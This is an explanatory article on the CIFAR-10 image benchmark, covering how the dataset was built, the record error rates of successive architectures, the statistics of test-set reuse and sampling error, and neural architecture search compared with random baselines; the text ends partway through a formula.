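# CIFAR-10 as a benchmark: its history, its saturation, and what its rankings of architectures show

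## How CIFAR-10 was made and what its accuracy score measures (2008–2010)

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small colour photographs, each showing an object from one of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made it at the University of Toronto and released it in 2009, naming it after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funded the work. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and is stored as 3,072 numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The training set, from which a program learns the classes, has 5,000 images of each class, or 50,000 in all. The test set has 1,000 of each, or 10,000 in all, which researchers hold back to measure how often the trained program names the object correctly.

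CIFAR-10 became one of the most widely used benchmarks in machine learning. A benchmark is a fixed task with a fixed score, so anyone can compare their program with everyone else's. Programs are ranked by their scores on the test set, but "anything goes on the training set", as *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, puts it. The programs tested on CIFAR-10 are mostly neural networks, and researchers have treated the rankings as evidence about which network designs are better.

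That reading could be wrong for two reasons. Years of competition on the same 10,000 test images may have favoured networks that happen to do well on those images. Or the networks may do well on any images like CIFAR-10's, including new ones, but have no advantage on other kinds of images. The origin of the images is relevant to both possibilities.

### From web searches to ten classes

The photographs come from a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, built by three researchers at MIT and New York University. *Tiny images* (Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, 2007) describes how they gathered it. They started with the roughly 75,000 non-abstract nouns in WordNet, a database of English words that also records which nouns name kinds of other things (a frigate is a kind of ship). A program searched for each noun on seven image search engines, including Google, Flickr and Altavista, and downloaded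 the results. After six months they had 95.7 million images, or 73.5 million after removing blank images and duplicates under the same noun. The collection grew a little more before they finished it.

They shrank every picture to 32×32 pixels as it arrived, partly because ordinary hardware could not store the originals. They also had evidence that people can recognise images at that size. In their experiments, people's accuracy at naming the type of scene in a colour image fell by only 7% when the image was shrunk from full size to 32×32, but dropped quickly at smaller sizes. Four observers asked whether shrunken photographs contained a car missed about one car in ten, but still did better than the best computer-vision programs of the day, which used the full-size photographs. Missing detail is therefore a poor explanation for a program's failures on images of this size.

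Each image in the Tiny Images dataset was labeled only with the noun used to search for it, and many of the images a search returns show something else. CIFAR-10 was an attempt to extract a correctly labeled subset. According to *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009), the team started each class with the images found under the class name. Because one search term yielded only about 3,000 images, including mislabeled ones, they added images found under narrower terms, such as "cargo ship", "ocean liner" and "frigate" for the class "ship".

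They then paid students to check the candidate images. Each student was given one class and only had to remove the images that did not belong to it. Under the written instructions, an image belonged if someone asked to name its main object would be quite likely to give the category's name. Students were to reject line drawings and pictures with two equally prominent objects, even if both were of the right class. They were to keep images with odd viewpoints, partly hidden objects or cluttered backgrounds. When in doubt, they were to reject the image, since a wrong inclusion was worse than a wrong exclusion. Students were paid by the hour, so they did not earn more by rushing.

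The researchers checked every label themselves. They also looked for duplicates by measuring the distance between images (the sum of squared differences between corresponding pixel values), with a threshold loose enough to catch the same photograph saved twice as a JPEG. Other researchers later found near-duplicates and wrong labels that these checks had missed. The original researchers then put a random 5,000 images of each class in the training set and the rest in the test set, so the two sets should not differ systematically.

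Under these rules, every image shows an object that a student and then a researcher found easy to name. The images still vary widely, and in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) stress that they have no standard viewpoint or scale. The classes also leave out some awkward cases, such as pickup trucks, which count as neither automobiles nor trucks. A CIFAR-10 score therefore measures how often a model correctly names one prominent, recognisable object when the answer is certain to be one of ten known classes.

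The same team used the same method to make a companion set, CIFAR-100, which has 600 images in each of 100 classes. These classes don't overlap with CIFAR-10's and fall into 20 broader groups, such as reptiles or household furniture.

80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, is no longer available. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, drew attention to racist and misogynistic slurs among its labels. The slurs came from WordNet, and the automated search had used them like any other noun. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported nearly 2,000 images under one racial slur. The creators apologised, withdrew the collection and asked everyone to delete their copies. In a statement reprinted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), they explained that they had not tried to clean it because there were too many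 images, and the images were too small for people to check reliably by eye. CIFAR-10 is still available, and the UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page lists it with a note about the retraction. Anyone who now wants new test images from the original source would have to take them from a collection that its creators have asked people not to use.

### Stealth bombers, lapdogs and flightless birds

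In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its search keyword so that they could build a new test set by repeating the original selection. The 25 most common keywords in each of the ten classes, 250 in all, cover more than 95% of the images.

The most common keyword among the airplanes is "stealth bomber", which accounts for 0.92% of the whole set, or about 9% of the airplanes, since each class is a tenth of the set. "Stealth fighter" accounts for another 8%, and "airplane" for less than 1%. Adding up other entries in the list shows that more than a third of the birds came from searches for flightless birds (cassowaries, ostriches, emus, rheas, kiwis), about a third of the cats from "tabby" and "tabby cat", and about a fifth of the dogs from three names for the Pekingese.

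A network can exploit such a mixture. If it treats a dark triangle against the sky as strong evidence for "airplane", its accuracy will rise on both the training and test images, and would rise just as much on new images collected with the same keywords. This is specialization to the dataset, meaning design choices that help on CIFAR-10's kind of picture and not elsewhere. Because it doesn't involve fitting the particular test images, it can be revealed only by pictures from a different source, not by a fresh sample from the same one.

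### The first scores

Krizhevsky's aim in the 2009 report was to study unsupervised learning, not to compare architectures. In unsupervised learning, a network finds useful features in images that carry no labels. Other groups had tried this on the tiny images without much success. Krizhevsky used restricted Boltzmann machines, networks with one layer of units for the pixels and one layer of hidden units. Training adjusts the connections so that real images become probable under the model, and the hidden units come to respond to features such as edges. The largest model had 10,000 hidden units, and training used about 2 million unlabelled images.

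Krizhevsky tested whether the learned features were useful by giving them to a simple classifier and counting its correct answers, since pictures of edge detectors could not show this. The test required reliably labelled images, which CIFAR-10 provided. The classifier did far better with the learned features than with raw pixels, and a network that started from the learned features and then adjusted them did slightly better still. The classifier's mistakes were also understandable. It often mistook cats for dogs but seldom mistook an animal for a vehicle, although it sometimes mistook a bird for a plane.

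That first report reached 65% accuracy, where random guessing would give 10%. Krizhevsky (2010) gives this figure in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks on CIFAR-10*, along with the two results that other researchers had published since, 71.0% and 74.5%, and a new result of 78.9%. The best score had therefore risen by 14 points in sixteen months. By then the score had also become the main result, and the 2010 report presents it as the state of the art.

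### Architecture and training recipe

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the result on. The network's architecture is its layers, their sizes and their connections, which a designer fixes before the weights reach their final values. The first layer of Krizhevsky's best 2010 network slides 64 filters, each 9×9 pixels, across the image, and also has 1,024 units that connect to every pixel. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the filters' output. That leaves 8,256 numbers, which feed a second layer of 9,024 units, and a final layer turns the result into ten probabilities, one for each class.

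The training recipe is everything that determines how the weights get their values. Here it included pretraining on 1.6 million unlabelled images, with 45 epochs (full passes through the images) for the first layer and 30 for the second. It also included the batch size of 128 images and the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the weights. Settings like these, which the researcher chooses instead of learning them from the data, are called hyperparameters. The most demanding networks in the report needed 45 hours of pretraining and 36 hours of further training on one graphics card. Krizhevsky remarks that most of this time went into the last fractions of a percent of improvement.

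Architecture and training recipe both affect the score. The network reached 70.67% with one layer, 75.12% with pooling added, and 78.90% with a second layer, and these are differences of architecture. The recipe can matter too. Krizhevsky's official web page for the dataset, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, gives a test error of 18% for a baseline network without data augmentation (altered copies of the training images, such as mirrored or cropped ones). Jasper Snoek kept that network's architecture, used a program to search for better hyperparameters, and reduced the error to 15%. Many new architectures improve the score by no more than three points. When a researcher presents a new architecture together with a new recipe, readers cannot tell from the score alone which one improved the result.

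### What the test score estimates

Accuracy on the training images is nearly worthless as a measure, because a large network can memorise them. The deep networks that Recht and colleagues examined usually got 100% of the training images right. Test accuracy is a better measure because it estimates how often the network would be right on new images from the same source. That estimate is sound as long as the test images did not influence any choice made in designing or training the network.

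In practice, researchers often use test scores to choose between versions of a model. The careful procedure is to set aside some of the training images as a validation set, make all choices with those, and use the test set once at the end. Krizhevsky followed this procedure for the learning rates in his 2010 report, but he also gave test scores for four versions of the network, from 77.27% to 78.90%, and the headline figure is the highest of them. Picking the best of four versions hardly inflates the score, but picking the best of thousands might, when many laboratories each start from the last winner.

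Suppose 100 networks would each classify exactly 90% of new images correctly. On a test set of 10,000 images, chance would give their scores a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, and if their errors were independent, the best network would score about 90.75%. Real networks tend to fail on the same images, so picking the best one inflates its score by less than this. The score still overstates the network's accuracy on new images from the same source, because the test set guided the choice. This is called adaptive overfitting.

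How would one detect it? The obvious way is to collect new test images and compare, but then a second difference creeps in, since the new images may be slightly easier or harder. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the change in a network's error into three parts that add up to the whole:

- the error on the old test set minus the error on the old source as a whole, which they call the adaptivity gap;
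- the error on the old source minus the error on the new source, the distribution gap;
- the error on the new source minus the error on the new test set, which is pure sampling luck, because nobody chose the network by looking at those images.

The adaptivity gap and the distribution gap can't be told apart for a single network, because nobody can measure its error on the full distribution a test set is drawn from. Comparing many networks gets around this problem. If adaptive overfitting were the main cause, later networks should lose more accuracy on the new images than earlier networks do, because they came from more rounds of selection.

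### Sampling error

The part due to luck has a simple formula. Treat each test image as a coin that comes up "correct" with probability p, the network's true accuracy. The variance of one such coin is p(1 − p), and the average over n independent coins has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error of a test accuracy is the square root of that:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The test accuracy is within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy about 95% of the time. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so at 90% accuracy the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about ±0.6 points. At 99% accuracy the standard error is about 0.1 points and the margin is about ±0.2.

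The early gains were well outside this margin of error. At 65% to 75% accuracy the margin is about ±0.9 points, and each new record beat the last by at least 3.5. As accuracy approaches 100%, the margin shrinks in points but grows relative to the number of errors. A network at 90% makes 1,000 errors, give or take 60, while one at 99% makes 100, give or take 20, so luck can change the better network's error count by a fifth.

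Comparing two networks on the same test images is somewhat more precise, because the images that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose one network makes 100 errors and the other 90, with 55 images misclassified by both. Then the first network alone misclassifies 45 images, and the second alone misclassifies 35. The standard error of the difference is close to the square root of 45 + 35, or about 9 images, which gives a 95% margin of about 18. The second network's lead of 10 is within that margin, so this evidence doesn't show which network is better, though a table of results would list 99.0% and 99.1%. The formula also leaves out seed variation, the small difference in accuracy between two copies of the same network trained with different random numbers.

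### Comparing two rankings

To ask whether a CIFAR-10 ranking holds on other images, one needs a number for how far two orderings agree. Rank correlation supplies it, running from 1 for identical orders through 0 for no relation to −1 for exact reversal. Spearman's rho, the commonest version, takes for each model the difference d between its two ranks. With n models (n no longer counts images here) and no ties,

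rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

If five networks rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one dataset and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another, four of them have moved by one place and the squared differences add up to 4. Spearman's rho is then 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order on both datasets, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here 8 of the 10 pairs agree and 2 do not, so tau is 0.6. The two measures are on different scales, so a tau of 0.6 does not indicate weaker agreement than a rho of 0.8.

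Both ignore the size of the gaps, so a swap between two networks 0.05 points apart counts as much as a swap between two that are 5 points apart. A high value across many models can also hide changes in order among the best ones. If the top five of 20 networks come out in reverse order on a second dataset and the other 15 keep their places, rho is still 0.97.

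## How CIFAR-10 became the standard test for new architectures (2010–2016)

In 2010, Krizhevsky's record-setting network classified 78.9% of the test images correctly, an error of 21.1%. By the end of 2016, the lowest published error had fallen to 3.46%, and papers proposing a new architecture usually included a CIFAR-10 score as evidence for it. Most papers from these years report error rather than accuracy, and one percentage point of error is 100 of the 10,000 test images.

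### From clustered patches to cuda-convnet

The next record came from a system with a single layer of features. In *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) cut random 6×6 patches from the training images, evened out their brightness and contrast, and "whitened" them to remove correlations between neighbouring pixels. They then used k-means, an old algorithm, to sort the patches into groups and kept the average patch of each group, called its centroid.

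They described a new image by comparing each of its patches with every centroid. The feature for a centroid is max(0, μ − z), where z is the patch's distance to that centroid and μ is its average distance to all the centroids, so the feature is zero for any centroid farther away than average. They added up the features within each quarter of the image and trained a linear classifier on the totals.

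Coates and colleagues wanted to show that researchers gave too much credit to clever learning algorithms. Spacing the image patches two pixels apart instead of one lowered accuracy by at least three points. A restricted Boltzmann machine with the wider spacing did only about as well as the crudest form of k-means with the narrower spacing. With 1,600 features and identical settings for every algorithm, k-means reached 77.9% test accuracy, a point below Krizhevsky's record, while the Boltzmann machine reached 72.4%. They then raised the number of features to 4,000 and got 79.6%. In *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*, Coates and Ng later reached 82.0% by stacking several layers of such features.

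In 2011 Krizhevsky started *cuda-convnet*, a free program for training convolutional networks on a graphics card. These networks used sliding filters like those of the 2010 network, but learned all their weights from the labelled images, without pretraining. The project's page lists 26% error after 80 seconds of training and 18% after 20 minutes. With shifted and mirrored copies of the training images, the error fell to 11% in 75 minutes. The slowest networks of 2010 had taken 81 hours to train on an older card, and the best of them had nearly twice as much error.

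### Harder than MNIST, cheaper than ImageNet

CIFAR-10 had two main alternatives. The older one, MNIST, has 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, and by 2013 it left little room for improvement. Two architectures published that year, maxout and Network in Network, made 45 and 47 errors on its 10,000 test images. They made 1,168 and 1,041 errors on CIFAR-10's test set, which is the same size.

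The other rival was ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network on 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 classes, and did considerably better than earlier programs. This success drew many researchers to convolutional networks, but few had the computing power to try dozens of designs at that scale. ImageNet has 24 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and networks commonly took them in at 224×224 pixels, which is 49 times as many pixels per image. One pass through the training set therefore meant processing nearly 1,200 times as much data.

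Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) report in *Striving for Simplicity* that training one of their networks on CIFAR-10 took up to 10 hours on one graphics card, while a leading ImageNet model could take several weeks. So they compared twelve designs on CIFAR-10, each at four learning rates. At 10 hours each, those 48 runs would take 20 days on a single card. On ImageNet they trained one network, with modest aims, for about four days. Forty-eight runs of that length would have taken more than six months.

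CIFAR-10 was also easy to obtain and use. At one byte per color value, its 60,000 images take up 184 megabytes. Popular software came with worked examples that used the dataset. BAIR's *Alex's CIFAR-10 tutorial, Caffe style*, for instance, reproduces Krizhevsky's results in Caffe, a deep-learning program from Berkeley. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests, ran one on CIFAR-10.

By 2010, CIFAR-10 was already among the datasets that deep-learning researchers used most, according to a blogger's conference notes, *NIPS 2010* (2010). *Classification datasets results*, a list that volunteers compiled up to about 2016, has 49 results for CIFAR-10, compared with 50 for MNIST and 31 for CIFAR-100. At NIPS 2017, one of the field's main conferences, CIFAR-10 was the second most common dataset, after MNIST, according to a count that Recht and colleagues cite.

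### New kinds of layer (2013–2014)

An ordinary unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. In *Maxout Networks*, Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2013) had each unit compute several weighted sums and pass on the largest. This lets the unit learn the shape of its response, and with enough sums it can approximate any convex function. They designed the unit for use with dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of the units at each step so that the network cannot depend on any one of them.

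Data augmentation removed nearly all of maxout's lead over Snoek's retuned version of Krizhevsky's network, which had the lowest previous error both with and without augmentation. Without augmentation, maxout cut the error from 14.98% to 11.68%, a difference of 330 test images. With shifted and mirrored training images, it cut the error from 9.50% to 9.38%, a difference of 12 images, which is well within the sampling margin of about ±0.6 points.

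Goodfellow and colleagues also tested how much of the gain came from their new preprocessing and larger models by giving both to networks of ordinary units. These networks beat the previous record too, but maxout still did clearly better.

*Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) replaced the normal convolutional filter, which computes one weighted sum for each patch of the image, with a small network of several layers that slides across the image in the same way. This amounts to following an ordinary convolution with 1×1 convolutions, which combine the outputs of different filters at a single position.

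"Network in Network" also removed the large, fully connected layers that usually came at the end. Its last layer produces one map for each class, and the average of each map is the score for that class. This averaging step, called global average pooling, has no weights to train, so it cannot overfit. The error on CIFAR-10 was 10.41% without data augmentation and 8.81% with it.

Lin and colleagues measured the effects of some of these parts separately. Replacing average pooling with a fully connected layer raised the error to 11.59%, or to 10.88% with dropout applied to that layer. Removing the dropout between the earlier layers instead raised it to 14.51%. Dropout, which is part of the training recipe, therefore contributed more to the result than average pooling did.

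Springenberg and colleagues asked which parts of a convolutional network were necessary at all, and took out pooling. To shrink the grid of filter outputs, they instead used an extra convolutional layer whose filters move two positions at a time. Since an extra layer might help by itself, they also trained a version that had the extra layer and kept the pooling. For the largest of their three base designs the errors were:

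- 9.74% for the original, with pooling;
- 9.31% with an extra layer and pooling;
- 9.08% with an extra layer in place of pooling.

The version with pooling did slightly better in one of the other two designs. The extra layer explains most of the gain, and pooling made little difference. With ordinary augmentation, the best network's error fell to 7.25%, lower than any they had found at that level of augmentation. The network had about 1.3 million weights, compared with more than 6 million for Maxout.

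### Shortcuts past the layers (2015–2016)

Adding layers had helped up to a point, beyond which networks became hard to train. In a plain network every layer transforms everything it receives, and both the image information and the corrections to the weights deteriorate on their way through a long chain of layers. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, gave each layer the option of copying its input. If x is the input and H(x) is what an ordinary layer would make of it, the output of their "highway" layer is

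y = H(x)·T(x) + x·(1 − T(x))

In a highway network, the gate T(x) is a learned number between 0 and 1 for each unit. A layer copies its input where the gate is near 0 and transforms it where the gate is near 1. Training started with the gates near 0, so even a very deep network initially passed its input along mostly unchanged. On MNIST, highway networks of 100 layers trained about as well as shallow ones, while plain networks of that depth did far worse.

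On CIFAR-10 the highway network had an error of 7.60%, slightly worse than the all-convolutional network's 7.25%. Srivastava and colleagues wanted to show that deep networks could be trained in a single stage, not to break the record, so the better comparison is with another group's 19-layer network, which had needed two stages of training and hints from a second, already trained network. A highway network of about the same size reached 92.46% accuracy without hints, compared with 91.61% for the other group's network.

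Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun introduced the residual network, or ResNet, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Each block of layers computes a correction F(x) and adds it to the input without the gate used in highway networks, so that y = x + F(x). If a correction would not help, training only has to push F towards zero. On CIFAR-10, a plain network with 110 layers had an error above 60%, while a ResNet of the same depth reached 6.43%. More depth did not always help, since a ResNet with 1,202 layers and eleven times as many weights had an error of 7.93%.

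Other groups quickly modified the design. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) lists an error of 5.46% for a 164-layer version with the operations inside each block reordered, and 5.25% for "stochastic depth", which skips randomly chosen blocks during training but uses all of them for testing. Sergey Zagoruyko and Nikos Komodakis reported 4.0% with Wide ResNet, which has fewer layers and many more filters in each. *Let's Keep It Simple*, by Hasanpour, Rouhani and colleagues (2016), reports that a wide network of only 16 layers outperformed all the earlier residual networks. In DenseNet, by Gao Huang and colleagues, a layer receives the outputs of all the earlier layers in its block, side by side rather than added together. Its best error was 3.46%.

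The table gives the errors each group reported for its own system. "Light" augmentation means small shifts and mirroring. "Heavy" augmentation also changes the size, angle and colour of the images.

| Year | System | Augmentation | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Krizhevsky's two-layer network | none | 21.1% |
| 2011 | k-means, 4,000 features | none | 20.4% |
| 2011–12 | cuda-convnet | none | 18% |
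| 2011–12 | cuda-convnet | light | 11% |
| 2013 | Maxout | none | 11.68% |
| 2013 | Maxout | light | 9.38% |
| 2013 | Network in Network | none | 10.41% |
| 2013 | Network in Network | light | 8.81% |
| 2014 | All-convolutional network | none | 9.08% |
| 2014 | All-convolutional network | light | 7.25% |
| 2014 | All-convolutional network, large version | heavy | 4.41% |
| 2014 | Fractional max-pooling, 100 passes per image | heavy | 3.47% |
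| 2015 | Highway network | light | 7.60% |
| 2015 | ResNet, 110 layers | light | 6.43% |
| 2016 | Wide ResNet | light | 4.0% |
| 2016 | DenseNet | light | 3.46% |

Benjamin Graham's fractional max-pooling network of December 2014 had a lower error than the later highway network, ResNet and Wide ResNet, and DenseNet beat it by only one test image. Graham's network was very large, trained on heavily altered images, and averaged its predictions over 100 passes through each test image. Its error with a single pass was 4.50%, and averaging lowered that by a full percentage point. The famous architectures of 2015 and 2016 were informally compared with one another under lighter conditions, with about the same modest augmentation for all of them.

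### The results table as an argument

A typical paper of this period describes a new architecture, then lists its error in bold in a table, below the errors of older architectures. Recht and colleagues observe that in most published papers, improved scores on a few benchmarks had become the "main justification" for a new technique, and that researchers seldom explained why it should be a reliable improvement.

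Most of the older error rates in a paper's comparison table were copied from earlier papers. This saved weeks of computing, but the comparison is reliable only if the models were trained under similar conditions. Lin and colleagues and Springenberg and colleagues both used the same data augmentation as earlier papers to keep their results comparable, but many other training settings could still differ. *Residual Networks of Residual Networks* (2016), which adds longer shortcuts across groups of blocks, reports a new run of the 110-layer ResNet with an error of 5.43%, one point lower than the published 6.43%. The new architecture reached 5.08%, which is 1.35 points better than the published ResNet result but only 0.35 points better than the new run.

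That paper reports the gain as a relative improvement of 6.4% because the leading methods all had "similarly small error rates". The gain amounted to 35 fewer misclassified test images. At an error rate of about 5%, the sampling margin on a single score is ±43 images.

Records also fell so quickly that a result could be beaten before its paper was finished. Hasanpour and colleagues proposed a simple 13-layer network and announced a state-of-the-art result on CIFAR-10. In a footnote, they wrote that Wide ResNet had beaten it while they were preparing the paper, but that they still had the best result without data augmentation and the best ratio of accuracy to number of weights. Using separate categories like these allowed several architectures to hold records at the same time.

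Authors could also choose which competing methods to include in their comparisons. The founder of the volunteers' list started it out of frustration with papers that left out the best ones, according to its introductory page, *Who is the best at X ?*. Anyone could submit a result, and the founder checked each one. The list corrected the omissions, but it ranked networks by accuracy alone, regardless of their size or the augmentation they used. The all-convolutional network is second because of its large version. ResNet is eighth, below Andrej Karpathy, who scored 94% by sorting images by hand for *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011). The best programs at the time scored about 80%.

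ResNet was more important than its eighth-place ranking suggests. A 152-layer version won the 2015 ImageNet competition, and much of the later work, including Wide ResNet, started from its residual block, which adds its result to its input. The most important part of the CIFAR-10 experiments was the comparison between plain and residual networks of the same depth, which a ranking of best scores leaves out.

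### Choosing models by their test scores

Several of these groups were careful with the test set. Goodfellow et al. and Lin et al. held back 10,000 training images for validation, used them to choose hyperparameters, and then retrained on all 50,000. Retraining lowered maxout's error from 13.2% to 11.68%. Srivastava et al. also used validation images to choose their learning rates.

Others let test scores influence their choices. Coates and colleagues chose their settings by cross-validation, but moved to 4,000 features only after seeing a good test score with 1,600, which took them 0.7 points past Krizhevsky's record. Springenberg and colleagues trained each network at four learning rates and reported the best result, without mentioning a validation set for choosing it.

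A milder form of selection was to run the same network several times and put the best score first. Kaiming He and colleagues trained the 110-layer ResNet five times and, following the highway networks paper, reported both the best error, 6.43%, and the average, 6.61%, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Chance is enough to explain the 0.18-point gap, because the best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean, or 0.19 points here. The volunteers' list gives only the best ResNet result, as an accuracy of 93.57%.

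Even a group that never looked at a test score before its final run relied on other groups' scores, because it copied design choices from networks that had done well on the same 10,000 test images. Network in Network took its preprocessing and the number of filters in each layer from maxout. One of Springenberg's three base designs was a variant of Network in Network, and the highway network used global average pooling taken from Network in Network. Recht and colleagues count both this borrowing and tuning within a single paper as reuse of the test set, and write that the practice was "commonly accepted" by 2018.

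## Architecture search by computer, and how much of its gains were noise (2016–2020)

Until 2016, people designed nearly all the architectures in CIFAR-10's results tables, usually by changing part of an earlier winner. In neural architecture search (NAS), a program does this work. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, divide such a system into three parts: a search space (the set of designs the program can consider), a search strategy (the method for picking which designs to try), and a way of estimating how good each design is. On CIFAR-10 the estimate was usually accuracy on a validation set, so a program could compare thousands of designs without using the test images.

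### From 22,400 GPU-days to five

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller outputs a sequence of choices, each depending on the ones before it. For every layer it picks a filter height and a filter width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each), a number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64) and which earlier layers to take input from. Even without the choice of inputs, there are 64 options per layer, or about 10²⁷ possible designs with 15 layers.

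The search repeats four steps:

1. The controller outputs a design.
2. The program builds that network and trains it for 50 epochs on 45,000 of the training images.
3. It measures the network's accuracy on the other 5,000. The reward R is the best accuracy of the last five epochs, cubed.
4. It adjusts the controller's weights, so that choices with high rewards become more likely.

The adjustment follows an old rule called REINFORCE. For a design made of the choices a₁, a₂ and so on, the change in the controller's weights is proportional to

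(R − b) · Σ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Here P is the probability that the controller gave to a choice, ∇ is the direction of change in the controller's weights that raises this probability fastest, and b is a running average of earlier rewards. A design's choices become more likely if its reward is above that average and less likely if it is below.

Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics cards. They chose the network with the best validation accuracy, tuned its learning rate and three other settings, and computed its test score once. Picking the best of 12,800 therefore inflated the winner's validation score but not its test score.

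The best design from the search had an error of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which gave the network five times as many weights and cut the error to 3.65%. It misclassified 19 more test images than the best DenseNet. Zoph and Le had also chosen the positions of the two pooling layers themselves, so the network was partly designed by hand.

In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) narrowed the search to a small module called a cell. People decide how many copies to stack and how many filters to use. The copies have the same structure but separate weights. There are two kinds of cell, one that keeps the size of the image grid and one that halves its height and width. Each cell has five blocks, and for each block the controller picks two inputs, an operation for each input and a way to combine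 the results. The 13 available operations were already common in hand-made networks.

This search, which produced the network NASNet-A, used 500 graphics cards for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one card working for one day). Zoph and Le's search had taken 22,400 GPU-days on slower cards. A small version of NASNet-A had an average error of 2.65%, and a large version had 2.40%.

Esteban Real and colleagues found AmoebaNet by applying evolution to the same kind of cell. Their program keeps a population of trained designs. At each step it draws a few at random, copies the best and changes one connection or operation in the copy. It then trains the new design, adds it to the population and removes the oldest one.

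Each of these searches trained thousands of networks separately. ENAS, a system from 2018, avoided this by treating every candidate as a part of one large network. The candidates share its weights, so scoring one takes a quick pass over validation images instead of hours of training. DARTS, by Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang, also trains a single large network, but without a controller. It puts all the candidate operations on each connection at once and blends their outputs. For an input x, the connection passes on

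Σ wₒ · o(x), where wₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(α)

The sum runs over the operations o, and the shares wₒ add up to 1. Training alternates between adjusting the filters on training images and adjusting the α values on validation images. Because the output changes smoothly with α, the program can compute which way to move each value instead of guessing. At the end it keeps the operations with the largest shares, and the researchers train the resulting network from scratch.

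The errors and costs of AmoebaNet, ENAS and DARTS in this table are those collected by Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*:

| System | Search strategy | Test error | Weights (millions) | Search cost (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, 2016 | reinforcement learning | 3.65% | 37.4 | 22,400 |
| NASNet-A, small, 2017 | reinforcement learning on cells | 2.65% | 3.3 | 2,000 |
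| AmoebaNet-B, 2018 | evolution | 2.55% | 2.8 | 3,150 |
| ENAS, 2018 | reinforcement learning, shared weights | 2.89% | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| DARTS, 2018 | gradient | 2.76% | 3.3 | 5 |

The ENAS figure is a single result, while the errors of NASNet-A, AmoebaNet-B and DARTS are averages over several training runs. Even averages for the same network can differ between papers. *Multi-objective Neural Architecture Search with Almost No Training* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) lists the small NASNet-A at 2.91%, 26 test images worse than the original figure. Apart from Zoph and Le's early network, ENAS and DARTS, all the systems in the table are within 11 images of one another, and DARTS is only 21 images behind the best.

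### Random designs as a baseline

A low error shows that a system works as a whole, but not that the search strategy chose well, because a design picked at random might do as well if most designs in the search space are good. The obvious check is to test random designs, but the papers on early low-compute methods hardly did this. The ENAS paper tried one random design, and the DARTS paper tried 24, the best of which had an error of 3.29%.

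Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing as DARTS. One version began training many random designs, repeatedly dropped the worst performers and trained the rest for longer. It tried more than 700 designs in 9 GPU-days. The design it selected averaged 3.03% error over ten training runs, and the best of those runs, at 2.85%, beat the published ENAS result.

Li and Talwalkar's other version of random search used shared weights. It trained one large network by giving each batch of images to a randomly drawn design, used the resulting weights to score thousands of random designs, and trained the most promising ones from scratch. The best one had an average error of 2.85%. In the same paper, a rerun of DARTS, a more elaborate method, reached 2.78%, which is a difference of seven test images. Li and Talwalkar then repeated their own search five times and got averages from 2.86%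 to 3.00%, so their main result of 2.85% was the best of six searches.

Random search still selects the best of the designs it samples, so Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used a lower baseline, a single random design with no selection. They ran each search ten times with different random seeds, drew ten random designs from the DARTS search space, and trained all the resulting designs for 600 epochs. The random designs averaged 96.44% accuracy, DARTS 96.62%, ENAS 96.79%, and NAO, which learns to predict a design's accuracy from its description, 96.86%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods perform about as well as random selection. This fairly describes the size of the gains, all below half a percentage point, but by their own test the gains are statistically significant for ENAS and NAO, though not for DARTS.

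Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, extended the comparison to eight methods and five datasets. For each method they trained eight searched and eight random designs from its own search space, with its own training recipe, and computed the relative improvement

RI = 100 × (accuracy of searched designs − accuracy of random designs) / accuracy of random designs

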